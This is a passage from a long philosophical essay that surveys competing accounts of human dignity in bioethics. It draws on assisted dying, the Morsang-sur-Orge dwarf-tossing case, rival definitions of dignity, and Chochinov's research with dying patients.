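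Both sides of the debate over assisted dying appeal to dignity. Eijk and van Ittersum, in *Manual of Catholic Medical Ethics*, call "dying with dignity" an ambiguous concept for this reason. One side says that deliberately ending a life goes against the dignity of human life itself. The other says that a serious, incurable illness can make life so degrading that only ending it allows a dignified death. When the question returned to British politics in late 2024, a columnist in the Church Times complained that the two sides were adding to the confusion by using "dignity" to mean different things.

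Part of this dispute comes from the confusion that Baertschi found in an argument about euthanasia. Suppose a retired teacher with motor neurone disease says that needing strangers to wash her would take away her dignity, and a bishop replies that no illness can do that. Both can be right, because they mean different kinds of dignity. Holm argues that the philosophers who dismissed dignity were partly mistaken, because the word does have meaning. But he also argues that the idea of an undignified death matters less morally than supporters of legalisation claim, even if some ways of dying clash with the core of a person's life story, as one version of the idea holds.

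The teacher's case suggests why he may be right. She finds her condition undignified, which is a reason to do something about it, but it supports better nursing, more privacy and a different carer as much as it supports a lethal prescription. To get from her feelings to a change in the law, a campaigner has to add that the decision is hers to make. The argument depends mostly on this extra premise, which is about what others owe her as a person and so brings the argument back to inherent dignity.

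Supporters and opponents of assisted dying disagree here. Grey (2024), in *The Meaning of Dignity*, published by the Christian think tank Theos, traces much of the disagreement to two ideas of dignity, one based on autonomy and choice and the other on care and relationships. These ideas don't correspond neatly to the two sides. Reichstein (2019), in *A dignified death for all*, starts from a relational idea of dignity and concludes that criminalising assisted dying is irreconcilable with human dignity, because it condemns a small number of people to significant suffering. Kant's followers are divided as well. The philosopher Michael Cholbi, in *Dignity and Assisted Dying*, defends Kant's view that dignity gives us a fairly strict duty to preserve our own lives, against contemporary Kantians who appeal to dignity in support of assisted dying.

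If neither a relational nor a Kantian account of dignity settles whether assisted dying is permissible, a sceptic can take this as further evidence for the slogan charge, since perhaps people choose their conclusion first and then find an account to fit it. Cholbi's chapter is evidence against this, at least in his own case. He finds Kant's arguments against a right to assisted dying formidable, but he also identifies two kinds of "hopeless" situation that they do not cover. Someone who used dignity only to support a conclusion he had already reached would have no reason to look for such exceptions.

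### The man whom the court protected

In 1991 Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, began working for a company that put on "dwarf-tossing" shows in discotheques. He wore padding, and customers threw him onto an air bed. That October the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town near Paris, banned one of the shows. Wackenheim and the company challenged the ban in court and won, but the town appealed. In *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge* (1995), the Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court, ruled for the town. The judges held that respect for the dignity of the human person is part of public order, which mayors have the power to protect. They found that the show undermined this dignity by using a disabled person as a missile, even though he wore protection, took part willingly and was paid.

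Wackenheim also appealed to dignity. Before this job he had been lonely and unemployed. The company paid him 20,000 francs a month and gave him a place in a troupe, and he had real ambitions for the first time in his life. After the bans he had no work. He told the UN Human Rights Committee that the ban was itself an affront to his dignity, "since dignity consists in having a job" (*Manuel Wackenheim v. France*, 2002).

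The judges had heard this argument from Patrick Frydman, a member of the court tasked with giving it an independent opinion. In *L'atteinte à la dignité de la personne humaine*, Frydman (1995) admitted that the argument was morally embarrassing. He noted that the interior minister, who had urged mayors to ban the shows, could hardly offer Wackenheim a job in the police, because the police had a minimum height. But Frydman thought consent was irrelevant. The law punishes an assault even when the victim has agreed to it, and he considered dignity an absolute concept that allows no concessions to individual views of it. He thought the payment made things worse, because dignity should not be for sale. He also thought it would be shocking to put one man's advantage before the humiliation of everyone with his condition.

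The legal theorists Deryck Beyleveld and Roger Brownsword supplied the standard terms for this kind of conflict in *Human Dignity in Bioethics and Biolaw* (2001). Dignity as empowerment supports a person's own choices, such as a patient's decision to refuse treatment. On this view, a mayor may not decide for Wackenheim that his job is beneath him, because Wackenheim has the standing to run his own life. Dignity as constraint limits choices, including the person's own. Nobody may use Wackenheim as a projectile, and he may not offer himself as one, because a human being is not a thing. The Council of Europe's ban on selling a kidney is another example of constraint. Beyleveld and Brownsword favour empowerment and criticise many uses of dignity as constraint.

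Inter Gentes' *“Dwarf Tossing”, Human Dignity and Individual Agency* uses the case to illustrate a tension between human rights that focus on dignity and those that focus on agency. This description associates dignity with the French state's side, but Wackenheim also said that the ban had damaged his dignity, not that his freedom should outweigh it. The state said that the ban had protected his dignity.

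Parts of Frydman's opinion are what Bagaric and Allan would have expected. He wrote that each person can decide only by inner conviction whether dwarf-tossing violates dignity, but later wrote that dignity leaves no room for subjective views. These claims are hard to reconcile, since Wackenheim had an inner conviction too. Frydman also conceded that ideas of what violates dignity change. In 1924 the same court had upheld a ban on a boxing match as brutal and contrary to "moral hygiene", and he thought people a century earlier had been more shocked by erotic shows than by the exhibition of "freaks".

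Other parts of Frydman's opinion contain reasons that an opponent can examine. He argued that customers were attracted by the chance to throw a person as if he were an object, and that the advertising emphasized the performer's dwarfism. He also distinguished the show from a human cannonball act in a circus, partly because the throwers were drunken customers rather than professional performers. Much of this argument would have failed if the company had hired anyone light enough and had not advertised anyone's disability. The French government later acknowledged to the UN committee that a discussion about throwing people of ordinary size would "take a very different form".

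Pinker also mentioned dwarf-tossing in his essay. He allowed that it might encourage people to mistreat all dwarfs, but said a ban would need evidence of this. Frydman had very little. He cited protests from a national association of people of short stature and from the actress Mimie Mathy, who has dwarfism. These show that many people with dwarfism felt insulted, but not that anyone treated them worse because of the shows. Good evidence of worse treatment might have justified a ban even to those who see dignity as empowerment, since the other people with dwarfism had not consented. Without such evidence, the ban depends on the claim that Wackenheim could not waive his own dignity.

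The UN committee did not decide whether he was right that his dignity lay in his job. It had admitted only his complaint of discrimination, which it rejected, reasoning that people with dwarfism were the only ones whom customers could throw. It did accept that considerations of human dignity could form part of public order. The question is still open in France. In 2025 the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge and two legal scholars, introducing a conference for the thirtieth anniversary of the French judgment, wrote that it continues to inspire debate (Duranton, Houtcieff and Renaudie, 2025, *Programme des Entretiens de Morsang sur Orge*).

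### We all declare for liberty

These disagreements do not show that dignity is an empty concept. In an 1864 speech in Baltimore, Abraham Lincoln said that everyone declares for liberty, but "in using the same word we do not all mean the same thing". Some meant that each man may do as he pleases with himself and the product of his labour, and others that some men may do as they please with other men. When a shepherd drives a wolf from a sheep's throat, Lincoln said, the sheep thanks him as a liberator and the wolf denounces him for destroying liberty. Lincoln did not conclude that "liberty" was meaningless or that the wolf was right.

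People on both sides of many disputes also appeal to equality. Some say a university that favours black applicants violates equality by treating people differently by race, while others say equality requires the university to make up for past discrimination. Commonweal made the same point about respect for persons, which both supporters and opponents of legal abortion invoke. If a word is empty whenever both sides use it, Macklin and Pinker will lose the terms they wanted to keep. Bagaric and Allan could accept this and discard those terms too, but they would then need a principle that people don't invoke on both sides. Welfare is not such a principle, since people constantly disagree about which policy makes everyone better off.

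Philosophers often explain such disputes by distinguishing a concept from rival conceptions of it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls observed that people with very different ideas of justice can agree that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims. This shared idea is the concept, and a conception adds an account of which distinctions are arbitrary and what balance is proper. The concept of human dignity is the usual definition, an equal worth that limits what others may do. Empowerment and constraint are conceptions of it, because each specifies where the limits lie and who, if anyone, can waive them.

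The distinction does not apply to every word that people use in different ways. If one person says that banks lend money and another says that banks are muddy, they do not have rival conceptions of a bank, because they are talking about different things. A defender of dignity therefore has to show that people who disagree about it are talking about the same thing.

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes checking whether a dispute is only about a word by forbidding the word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Without the word "dignity", the retired teacher says that she would hate strangers to wash her, and the bishop says that she would be worth no less if they did. Each can accept what the other says, so that part of their argument was only about a word. But suppose she also says that other people must let her decide when to die, because it is her life,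 and he says that nobody may deliberately end an innocent life, including her own. They still disagree, without using the word, about what we owe to a person because of her worth.

It also helps if both sides recognise the same clear cases. Wackenheim never claimed that a company could throw a man with dwarfism against his will. *Defending Human Dignity* (Kass, 2008) opens with a remark by the Polish philosopher Leszek Kołakowski that without human dignity we could not say what is wrong with slavery. People who agree about slavery but disagree about assisted dying can at least start by arguing about which features of slavery made it wrong. But the agreement may not reach far. In *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights*, McCrudden (2008) finds a basic minimum core in the way judges use the word, but little common understanding of what dignity requires beyond it.

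Finally, each side should be able to say what would count against its view. Cholbi can, and so could Frydman when he discussed the advertising. The committee in the first section, which called cloning contrary to human dignity without giving reasons, could not, and the charge that dignity is just a slogan fully applies to it. Agreeing on a conclusion does not remove the need to say what would count against it. The New Atlantis' *Human Dignity and Public Bioethics* reports that even members of the President's Council who largely agreed on practical questions differed about what dignity means. They may not have simply adjusted the meaning to suit their conclusions, but dignity may also have had little to do with how they reached them.

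Pinker could reply that this leaves dignity useless in both kinds of case. Where people agree about it, as they do about genocide, he thinks we hardly need the concept to say what is wrong, and where they disagree, it does not tell us who is right. He is right that the concept alone will not decide a hard case, but it does exclude some answers. One answer Schulman lists for the premature baby is that dignity rests on our higher mental capacities, so it would be wrong to bring into the world a person who will always lack them. Inherent dignity rules this out because it does not depend on abilities. Two answers remain, that doctors must make every reasonable effort because all human lives have equal dignity, and that respect for the parents' dignity leaves the decision to them. Nor could the French government have used inherent dignity to argue that Wackenheim's wishes mattered less because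 of his disability.

Dignity is not a boundless concept, contrary to what Bagaric and Allan claimed, but someone who relies on it still can't know which conception a judge or an official will apply. Wackenheim believed dignity supported his case, but the court upheld the ban in the name of human dignity. The company gave up the shows, and he lost his job.

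## What definite meanings have defenders given the word?

Defining dignity exactly before a case reaches court could spare people the uncertainty Wackenheim faced. Several philosophers have offered definitions since Macklin's editorial. In 2010 Alasdair Cochrane, a political theorist at the London School of Economics who also writes about animal rights, examined the ones he found most plausible and rejected them all.

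### Cochrane's challenge

In *Undignified bioethics* (2010), Cochrane distinguished four conceptions of dignity: virtuous behaviour, inherent moral worth, Kantian dignity and species integrity. He accepted that all four are coherent, although Macklin had called one use of the word hopelessly vague. But Cochrane argued that each conception has a fundamental flaw, so bioethics should do without dignity altogether.

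He challenges the idea of inherent moral worth by asking what about human beings gives every one of them such extraordinary worth. In passages that First Things' *Pushing a Dangerous Anti-Human Exceptionalism* quotes, he considers language, moral action, sociality, sentience and self-consciousness, and finds that each is missing in some humans. He concludes that simply stipulating that all humans and only humans have this worth is "arbitrary and unhelpful". BioEdge's *Human dignity under fire again in leading bioethics journal* complains that he left out rationality, but some humans lack that too.

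The other three conceptions have weaknesses. Virtuous behaviour comes in degrees, so a patient who screams has less of it than one who stays calm, but the staff don't owe her any less. Kant based dignity on reason, which newborns do not yet have and people with severe dementia have lost. Species integrity, the idea that a creature should be able to live in the way typical of its kind, often comes up in arguments against genetic enhancement. But a person might live well without being typical. BioEdge reports that Cochrane thinks well-being is enough for a flourishing life, and anyone who believes this has no reason to value species integrity for its own sake.

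Cochrane would replace dignity with moral status, the standing of a being whose interests count morally for its own sake, and have people argue about which characteristics give a being that standing. An advantage is that this leaves the answer open, since a chimpanzee might turn out to have moral status and an early embryo might not. But changing the term doesn't answer the question. Anyone who thinks that a newborn and a professor have equal moral status still has to explain why, just as a defender of dignity does.

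De Melo-Martín (2012), in *An Undignified Bioethics*, replied that several of the flaws lie in Cochrane's understanding of the four conceptions, not in the conceptions themselves. She also argued that if such flaws were enough to discard a concept, we would be left with "a bioethics without much ethics at all". In a passage quoted by BioEdge, she cites Aristotle's advice not to expect the same precision in every subject. This is a good answer to someone who demands clear-cut results in hard cases, but it helps less with inherent worth, where Cochrane asked for a reason, not precision.

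### Schroeder's four concepts

The philosopher Doris Schroeder thinks much of the trouble comes from treating dignity as one idea. *Dignity: Two Riddles and Four Concepts* (Schroeder, 2008) begins with two puzzles. The first is that both sides of the debate over assisted dying appeal to dignity. The second is that people asked to imagine a dignified person think of someone like Nelson Mandela and never of a torturer, although the Universal Declaration attributes inherent dignity to both.

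She solves both puzzles by separating four concepts. Kantian dignity, in its modern form, is an inviolable property of all human beings that gives them the right never to be treated simply as a means. Aristocratic dignity is conduct that suits a superior rank. Comportment dignity is behaviour that meets society's expectations of good manners and bearing. Meritorious dignity is a virtue that combines courage, justice, wisdom and temperance with a sense of one's own worth. Mandela had a great deal of meritorious dignity and a torturer has none, but both have the same Kantian dignity. Christian opponents of assisted dying appeal to the Kantian concept, while campaigners for it are thinking of comportment and meritorious dignity.

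A person can have dignity in one sense and lack it in another. Schroeder quotes a scene from *Crime and Punishment* in which a poor young woman in battered gloves reminds an admirer of a queen mending her stockings in prison. The young woman has a queen's bearing but no rank. In a novel by Jonathan Coe, a sleepless man on a train despises the other passengers for dozing with their mouths open. They lose some comportment dignity but no other kind.

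One of Schroeder's medical examples is harder to sort because it involves two kinds of dignity. In 1995 a prisoner dying of AIDS in a Washington jail lay in soiled bedding for ten days. The medical staff would not treat him because of the stench, and he died tied to a wheelchair. Schroeder says that pain, embarrassment and anxiety are irrelevant to Kantian dignity, because nobody can lose it. But on her definition this dignity also gives him a right, which the staff could violate. They violated it by failing to treat him as an end, even though they did not use him as a means. So he lost his comportment dignity and the staff violated his Kantian dignity, and the case is an outrage because of that violation.

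Her account is weakest on who has Kantian dignity. Kant restricted it to rational beings, but Schroeder extends it to all humans because international law and national constitutions have done so. She explicitly leaves aside what Kant's view implies for people whose rational capacities are diminished or absent. Cochrane asks about those people, so her definition answers the charge of ambiguity but not his question.

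Ferdynus compared her list with typologies by three other writers and found a version of inherent dignity in all four, under names such as "ontological dignity" and *Menschenwürde*. The writers disagree more about how to divide the kinds of dignity that people can gain and lose. It would be surprising for all four to separate inherent dignity from the rest if the word had no settled uses.

### Killmister's standards

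Suzy Killmister accepts Schroeder's distinctions but thinks hospital staff need to know how the concepts are connected. She argues that dignity gives staff very little guidance if it is only something nobody can lose, and that some patients have none to begin with if it is only good conduct. On the second view, a man who has never controlled his bowels could not complain that soiled sheets violate his standards.

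She joins the two by defining dignity as "the inherent capacity for upholding one's principles". The definition depends on a distinction between a capacity, which is a latent potential, and an ability, which a person can use now. An injured athlete has lost the ability to compete but keeps the capacity, because treatment could restore the ability. Torture can likewise take away a prisoner's ability to be brave or honest while leaving his capacity for principled action intact. Other people violate someone's dignity when they take away this ability but not the capacity, so that the person still has standards but can't live by them.

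Killmister thinks respecting autonomy means respecting people's self-government, whereas respecting dignity means respecting their self-worth. Two women may have the same examination, with equal control over whether it happens, yet only the one whom passers-by can see feels humiliated. On this view, a curtain can matter so much because it protects her self-worth, even though it doesn't affect her autonomy.

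The standards are the patient's own, so they can be objectionable. A racist patient may feel humiliated when a black doctor treats him. Killmister says that this does compromise the patient's dignity, but that equality, respect for persons and the doctor's own dignity outweigh it. She thereby gives up the usual view that dignity takes priority over other considerations, and treats it as one among several.

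A more serious objection is that some people can't form standards at all. Healthy babies may be less of a problem, since Killmister says that an infant has the capacity for language before it has the ability, and the same reasoning would apply to principles. But on her account, people who have never been self-conscious and never will be do not have dignity, and it is unclear whether patients with advanced dementia do. She answers that staff have other reasons to treat these patients well, including the patients' pain and the staff's own professional principles. A nurse who neglects such a patient violates those principles and so damages her own dignity. Killmister also proposes, with some doubts, that a person's interest in not being humiliated may outlast her awareness of it, which would cover anyone who has ever been capable of shame. Finally, she suggests that doctors might assume every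 human has the capacity, since it is hard to tell who does.

Killmister defends leaving some people out of her definition by arguing that any definition with content risks doing so, because any reason given for why human life has value may not apply to some humans. Cochrane reached the same conclusion but gave up the word, which Killmister kept.

### Waldron's universal nobility

In his April 2009 lectures at Berkeley, *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, Jeremy Waldron built on the old Roman sense of dignity as rank. He suggested that dignity is a "high-ranking legal, political, and social status", in the wording of a draft of the second lecture, *Law, Dignity and Self-Control*, and that human dignity is the assignment of this status to everyone. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his central hypothesis that "the modern notion of human dignity involves an upwards equalization of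 rank".

English law provides an example of levelling up. Creditors could once have a commoner arrested for debt but not a peer. Countries that abolished imprisonment for debt gave everyone the peer's protection, though they could also have made people equal by letting creditors arrest peers. "Degrade" originally meant to lower someone in rank, and on this account officials violate a person's dignity when they treat her as someone of low rank, for example by striking her, refusing her a hearing or making her grovel.

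A rank can still give people valuable rights when everyone holds it, even if it no longer seems like a rank. *Dignity's Due*, a review in History News Network, recalls that Ishmael, in *Moby-Dick*, found something absurd in the idea that democracy gives everybody the dignity of kings. Some privileges of rank do disappear when everyone has them, such as the right to go through the door first. But protection from arrest for debt is just as useful to a duke after his gardener gets it, and so are most of the rights that matter in a hospital or a police station.

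Waldron's account can also cover people who have lost their reason, because hereditary rank never depended on ability. George III was still king in the last years of his life, when he was blind and deranged and his son governed as regent. If every human being holds rank in the same way, a woman with advanced dementia keeps hers, though somebody else may have to exercise some of its rights for her.

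But a legal system can take away any status it gives. In 1935 the Nuremberg Laws stripped German Jews of citizenship, so their legal rank was low. These laws could violate their dignity only if that dignity did not come from the legislature. Waldron could say that everyone *ought* to have the high rank, and most people would agree, but then dignity would rest on the reason they ought to have it rather than on the rank itself. Rosen (2009), in *Replies to Jeremy Waldron*, was sympathetic to the basic project but disagreed about both the analysis and the history. Waldron's idea does give judges a definite test, which is whether an official would have dared to treat a duke the same way.

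### Foster's sums

The barrister and ethicist Charles Foster defines dignity as a person's flourishing. In a passage quoted in First Things' *Standing Against the Human "Dignity Deniers"*, he describes it as "objective thriving" under whatever bodily, social or other conditions a person has to live with. "Objective" means that she can be wrong about how well she is doing. In one of Foster's cases, a girl with severe brain damage has her body uncovered in a casualty department. Some youths stare at her lustfully, and she enjoys the attention. Her feelings and choices give no reason to object to what they are doing, but Foster thinks it is plainly wrong.

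He includes everyone, even people who will never be conscious again. He argues that a permanently unconscious woman still has a life story, and that it is better for her if the story is a good one. If medical students practise intimate examinations on her, her story becomes worse even if she never knows.

Critics asked what this dignity forbids. Richard Huxtable (2015), in *Dignity's steer, dignity's subjects, dignity's synonyms?*, pointed out that if every human has dignity whatever anyone does, it is unclear when a practice is contrary to it. Foster also ties dignity to what humans do and have evolved to become. Huxtable therefore asked how Foster could object to anything humans do, including enhancing themselves, which Foster apparently considers an affront to dignity. Foster had found dignity in the reasoning of both the majority and the minority of the judges in *R v Brown*, a British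 case about the lawfulness of sadomasochistic acts.

Foster called this a potent argument and admitted that he had used it himself against somebody else's account. He answered that no definition of dignity will solve a problem alone, and that he had also supplied a method, which he calls transactional. BioEdge's *A dignified debate, but no ground made on dignity* quotes his description of the method. You identify everyone whose dignity a decision affects, estimate how much each person gains or loses, give each score a weight (a patient's would usually be higher than a hospital porter's), and add them up. A negative total rules out the action. If two actions are possible, the one with the higher total is better.

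This makes the concept usable, but the method is a form of aggregation, and an invented example shows the danger. Let twenty students each gain one point of dignity by becoming more competent at intimate examinations. The unconscious woman they practise on loses five, and her score has three times the weight of theirs:

20 × 1 − 3 × 5 = 5

The total is positive, so the examinations may go ahead, although Foster uses this case to show why we need dignity. He can reply with an argument he makes about whether doctors may take organs from unconscious patients, that a society that tolerates such things is toxic and makes it harder for everybody to thrive. If we count that damage, the total probably turns negative. But no one can measure the damage, and someone who has already reached a verdict can always find enough of it to support that verdict. Foster says he needs only a judgment about which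 of two considerations is larger, not exact figures, and he admits that this is "easier said than done".

Huxtable also wondered whether Foster needs the word "dignity" at all, since Aristotle had already written about flourishing. Macklin made the same charge of redundancy but proposed a different replacement. The charge seems right about Foster's definition, though he could reply that most theories of well-being would not count a bad story as a loss to the woman if she never learns about it.

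### Sulmasy's bananas

The physician and philosopher Daniel Sulmasy thinks Cochrane was wrong to look for a characteristic that every human has. His chapter in the President's Council volume *Human Dignity and Bioethics* (2008) distinguishes three uses of the word. Attributed dignity is worth that people confer on others, such as ambassadors. Inflorescent dignity belongs to someone who is flourishing or showing human excellence, for example by facing death with courage. Intrinsic dignity is the worth people have simply because they are human, and Sulmasy argues that the other two depend on it.

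Sulmasy defines intrinsic value as the value a thing has because of the kind of thing it is, whatever anybody thinks of it. Some kinds, such as stars and slugs, are natural, meaning they exist whether or not humans classify them. We recognise a member of a natural kind by comparing it with good specimens and knowing how such things typically develop, so an individual can belong without having all the typical features. Sulmasy's example is a supermarket bin of bananas. A banana is supposed to be yellow, but some in the bin are green, some are spotted and a few are nearly black, and they are all bananas.

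Sulmasy then defines intrinsic dignity as the value of members of any natural kind that has, as a kind, capacities such as language, rationality, love, free will and moral agency. A man in a coma has none of these capacities, but he is a member of a kind that does. Sulmasy adds that doctors rely on this reasoning whenever they diagnose anyone. They can call the man ill only because they have first recognised him as human and noticed that he lacks what humans typically have. Being unable to talk is not a sign of illness in a slug, because slugs do not typically talk.

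The account covers infants, people with dementia and permanently unconscious patients. Sulmasy says it also covers embryos, which he regards as humans at an early stage, as an acorn is an oak at an early stage. Angels and extraterrestrials would have dignity too if their kind had the right capacities. He excludes artefacts because he thinks they have only the value people give them. Watt similarly holds that people's core dignity comes from the rational and relational flourishing they are oriented towards, not from how they actually behave.

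Sulmasy thinks this dignity forbids killing people, treating them disrespectfully, or experimenting on them without consent. It also creates a duty to help them flourish, which is the basis of health care, though how much care a society owes depends on its resources. In his view, a hospital may stop a treatment because it doesn't work or because the patient finds it too burdensome, but never because it judges a disabled patient's life to be worth less.

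The disputed step is from the value of humanity as a kind to the value of each human. Even if rationality makes the kind valuable, it does not obviously follow that a human who will never be rational has the same value. The fact that humans can typically see is no reason to let a blind man fly an airliner. Sulmasy could answer that flying is a task that requires an ability, while having worth is not a task. That would remove the analogy, but it would not explain why a human who will never be rational shares the value of the kind.

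He argues for the same conclusion a second way, by elimination. Dignity might depend on how much pleasure and pain a life contains, on market price, on the active exercise of freedom, or on each individual's own definition. He argues that each of these conflicts with moral views that nearly everyone holds. If dignity depended on exercising freedom, for instance, babies and perhaps even sleeping people would have none. He concludes that it must come from being human. He admits that the argument isn't decisive, because it works only if the list of candidates is complete.

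The list omits the capacity to feel anything at all, which is a significant gap because a critic like Cochrane would propose something close to it. Babies, sleepers and nearly all patients with dementia have this capacity. Sulmasy says elsewhere in the chapter that having interests can't be the basis of our duties to one another because rodents have interests too, but this won't trouble someone who thinks that rodents matter morally. The permanently unconscious do lack the capacity to feel, so he can still say that his account protects patients whom its main rival does not.

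His case against euthanasia raises another difficulty. He says that we must never directly undermine intrinsic dignity, but also that no circumstances can eliminate it. If killing a patient can't reduce her dignity, "undermine" has to mean something like failing to recognise it. But it is unclear why a doctor who kills a patient at her own considered request, out of concern for her, must be failing to recognise her dignity. Huxtable's question to Foster applies here too.

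### The Catholic account

In April 2024 the Vatican's doctrinal office published *Dignitas Infinita*, a declaration that tries to clear up confusion about human dignity by distinguishing four kinds. Ontological dignity belongs to every person because she exists and God wills, creates and loves her, and nothing can take it away. Moral dignity depends on how people use their freedom, so a criminal can lose it. Social dignity depends on living conditions, and extreme poverty damages it. People lack existential dignity when illness, addiction or a violent home makes their lives seem unbearable or not worth living. The bishop who argued with the retired teacher could use this last term for what she fears losing.

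The declaration holds that everyone has dignity from conception to natural death, and it rejects the idea that only those who can reason have "personal" dignity. Its long list of violations includes some that almost everyone condemns, such as human trafficking and sexual abuse, and others that many people defend, such as abortion, surrogacy and euthanasia. It gives reasons for the disputed ones, arguing, for example, that surrogacy turns the child into an object and the woman who carries it into a mere means. Someone who knows a willing and well-treated surrogate can dispute this reasoning because the declaration states it.

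Leo XIV, who became pope in 2025, devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI, according to Newsweek's *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching* (November 2026). The Catholic account is attractive in that setting because it bases dignity on what people are, so they do not lose any of it when machines reason better than they do.

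Secular critics object that all of this depends on God. *Slaying the Swiss Unicorn of Animal Dignity*, a recent paper on animal ethics, says that religious writers often use dignity to defend theological positions without giving theological arguments. *Dignitas Infinita* avoids this criticism because it is openly theological, but its openness doesn't give an atheist a reason to accept it. The declaration says that reason alone can recognise human dignity, so its defenders owe the atheist an argument that doesn't mention God.

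Frantz, Rego and Barbas (2025), in *Human Dignity and the Metaphysical Crisis in Postmodern Ethics*, offer a meaning drawn from Aristotle and Aquinas. They argue that human nature is real and shared by all humans, not merely a name for a set of similar individuals. Each human is therefore what the Roman philosopher Boethius called an individual substance of a rational nature, even if injury or disease prevents that nature from showing. In *Human dignity and ontological foundations* (2026), they call reason and language manifestations of dignity, not conditions for having it. They also challenge secular theories that base dignity on mutual recognition by asking why we should respect someone whom nobody has recognised yet.

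This view is close to Sulmasy's and faces the same objection about the step from the kind to the individual. It is also still partly religious, since the soul they describe is oriented towards communion with God. They argue largely that without a shared human nature, dignity would be fragile and the weakest would be at risk. That may be true, but it shows only that we have reason to hope such a nature exists.

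Charles Camosy, a Catholic ethicist who took part in the exchange with Foster, gave a better reply to the demand for neutral foundations. He argued that every moral tradition, including care feminism and hedonistic utilitarianism, rests on a substantial idea of what is good. A utilitarian can't prove to a sceptic that suffering matters. Camosy seems right, though his argument gives neither the Catholic nor the utilitarian an advantage. Sulmasy adds that dignity is not an important word in the Hebrew or Christian scriptures, and that the first Western philosophers to make much of it were Roman Stoics. People who dismiss the concept as disguised Christianity therefore have its history partly wrong.

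### One patient in a corridor

People with advanced dementia are a good test for all these accounts, because they can still feel but may no longer hold standards or make plans. In *Care for well-being or respect for dignity?*, Formosa (2022) discusses the main objections to applying the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's conception of dignity in dementia care, including that it excludes these people. Some followers of Kant doubt that such a patient is still a person in his sense. *Dignity, Dementia and Death* argues that living on in this condition can be an affront to the dignity of the person the patient once was, but that Kant's view does not permit people to hasten their own deaths to avoid it.

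Imagine that a care assistant leaves an 84-year-old woman with advanced dementia undressed on a trolley in a busy corridor for twenty minutes. The woman was a private person all her life, but now she smiles at the people passing and seems content.

| Account | Does she have dignity? | What is wrong with leaving her there? |
|---|---|---|
| Schroeder | Yes on the modern Kantian definition, doubtful on Kant's own | She loses comportment dignity, and staff may be failing to treat her as an end |
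| Killmister | Only if her interest in her old standards survives | Staff breach the standards she used to hold, or else their own |
| Waldron | Yes, if the law gives her the same rank as everyone else | Staff treat her as someone of low rank |
| Foster | Yes | It makes her life story worse, though other people's dignity also counts |
| Sulmasy | Yes, as a member of the human kind | Staff fail to respect her worth |
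| *Dignitas Infinita* | Yes, because she exists and God loves her | Staff act against her ontological dignity |
| Cochrane, who rejects the concept | He would ask about her moral status instead | It is wrong if it harms her interests |

Everyone in the table could tell the assistant to fetch a blanket, but they differ about whom it is for. Sulmasy and the Vatican would say it is for the woman on the trolley as she is now. On Killmister's first answer, it is partly for the assistant, who has professional principles to live up to. On Killmister's second, it is for the private person the woman used to be. Cochrane would need to find an interest that the woman's exposure harms, which is harder because she is smiling. He could point to the cold, or to wishes she had before she became ill.

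The differences would matter more if someone had a reason to leave her uncovered. A lecturer with her family's permission might want to show forty students, in a warm room, how her skin has aged. Foster would have to add up the scores. Sulmasy would not, but he would still have to decide whether this was disrespectful or an ordinary part of teaching medicine, and he couldn't decide that from his definition of dignity alone.

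## Do patients mean something definite by dignity?

Harvey Chochinov, a psychiatrist at the University of Manitoba in Canada, asked real patients about dignity, whereas philosophers usually test their definitions against imagined ones. His research group became interested in the word because doctors often gave loss of dignity as the reason their patients wanted to die sooner. In *Defending dignity*, a reply to Macklin, Chochinov (2003) recalls the group's conclusion that "if dignity was worth dying for, it was certainly worth studying". He also recalls that hardly anyone had asked the patients themselves what they thought dignity was.

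### Asking people who are dying

The main study, published in The Lancet in 2002, covered 213 cancer patients with less than six months to live, recruited from two palliative care units in Winnipeg. Each patient rated their sense of dignity on a seven-point scale and answered questions about pain, mood, independence and the will to live. Sixteen, or 7.5%, said loss of dignity was a great concern. These sixteen were far more likely than the others to report psychological distress and distressing symptoms, to depend heavily on other people, and to have lost the will to live. In a second analysis of the same patients, *Defining dignity in terminally ill cancer patients*, 99, or 46%, felt at least some or occasional loss of dignity.

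Sixteen people is a small group, and the researchers estimated that the true share could be from 4% to 11%. They measured everything at one time, so they could not tell whether losing dignity makes people depressed or depression makes people feel undignified. Most patients felt their dignity was intact, and Chochinov suggested that dignity may be more resilient than people expect, or that good care may protect it, since all these patients were in specialist units.

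Chochinov's group also interviewed dying patients about what affected their dignity. Some spoke of physical comfort, and others of spiritual comfort or of still being the person they used to be. Some wanted to know that part of them would outlast their death. Many mentioned the staff's manner, because they took it as a sign of how much the staff thought they were worth. He argued against Macklin that these concerns include autonomy and respect but go beyond them. He also conceded that a critic could say his data do little to settle what dignity means. The concerns share only the fact that dying patients said each one affected their sense of dignity. A critic could add that the list covers nearly everything that can go wrong for a dying person.

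### Twenty-five problems

The group turned the interviews into a questionnaire, presented in *The Patient Dignity Inventory* (2008). Patients rate how much they are troubled by each of 25 problems, such as feeling like a burden, having less privacy or no longer feeling like the person they were. Among 253 people in palliative care, those troubled by some items tended to be troubled by the rest (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93, where 1 is the maximum), and those who filled it in twice gave similar answers (a correlation of 0.85).

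They then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. For example, if patients who worry about bathing also tend to worry about using the toilet, a single underlying factor may explain both answers. The researchers found five factors, which they named symptom distress, existential distress, dependency, peace of mind and social support. Together these accounted for 58% of the variation in the answers.

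Other researchers have also found the inventory reliable, but they disagree about its parts. A study of 127 hospice patients and a test of a Turkish version each found five factors, though not quite the same five. *Assessment of patients dignity in cancer care* (2014) tested a German version, could not reproduce the original factors and found four. *Validity and reliability of the Mandarin version of Patient Dignity Inventory* also found four. This disagreement is not a serious problem, because the case for dignity does not depend on its having exactly five components.

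None of the 25 items mentions dignity. "Feeling anxious" and "not being able to think clearly" could appear in a questionnaire about almost any serious illness. The high alpha shows that these troubles tend to occur together, but only the earlier interviews connect them to dignity. The researchers also counted the inventory's correlation with other measures of distress in its favour, but a sceptic can take the same result as a sign that it measures distress in general.

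### Trials of dignity therapy

Chochinov also developed a treatment called dignity therapy, in which a therapist spends about an hour asking a dying person what they are proud of, what they have learned, and what they want their family to know or remember. An editor turns the recording into a readable document, the therapist reads it back for corrections, and the patient gives it to anyone they choose.

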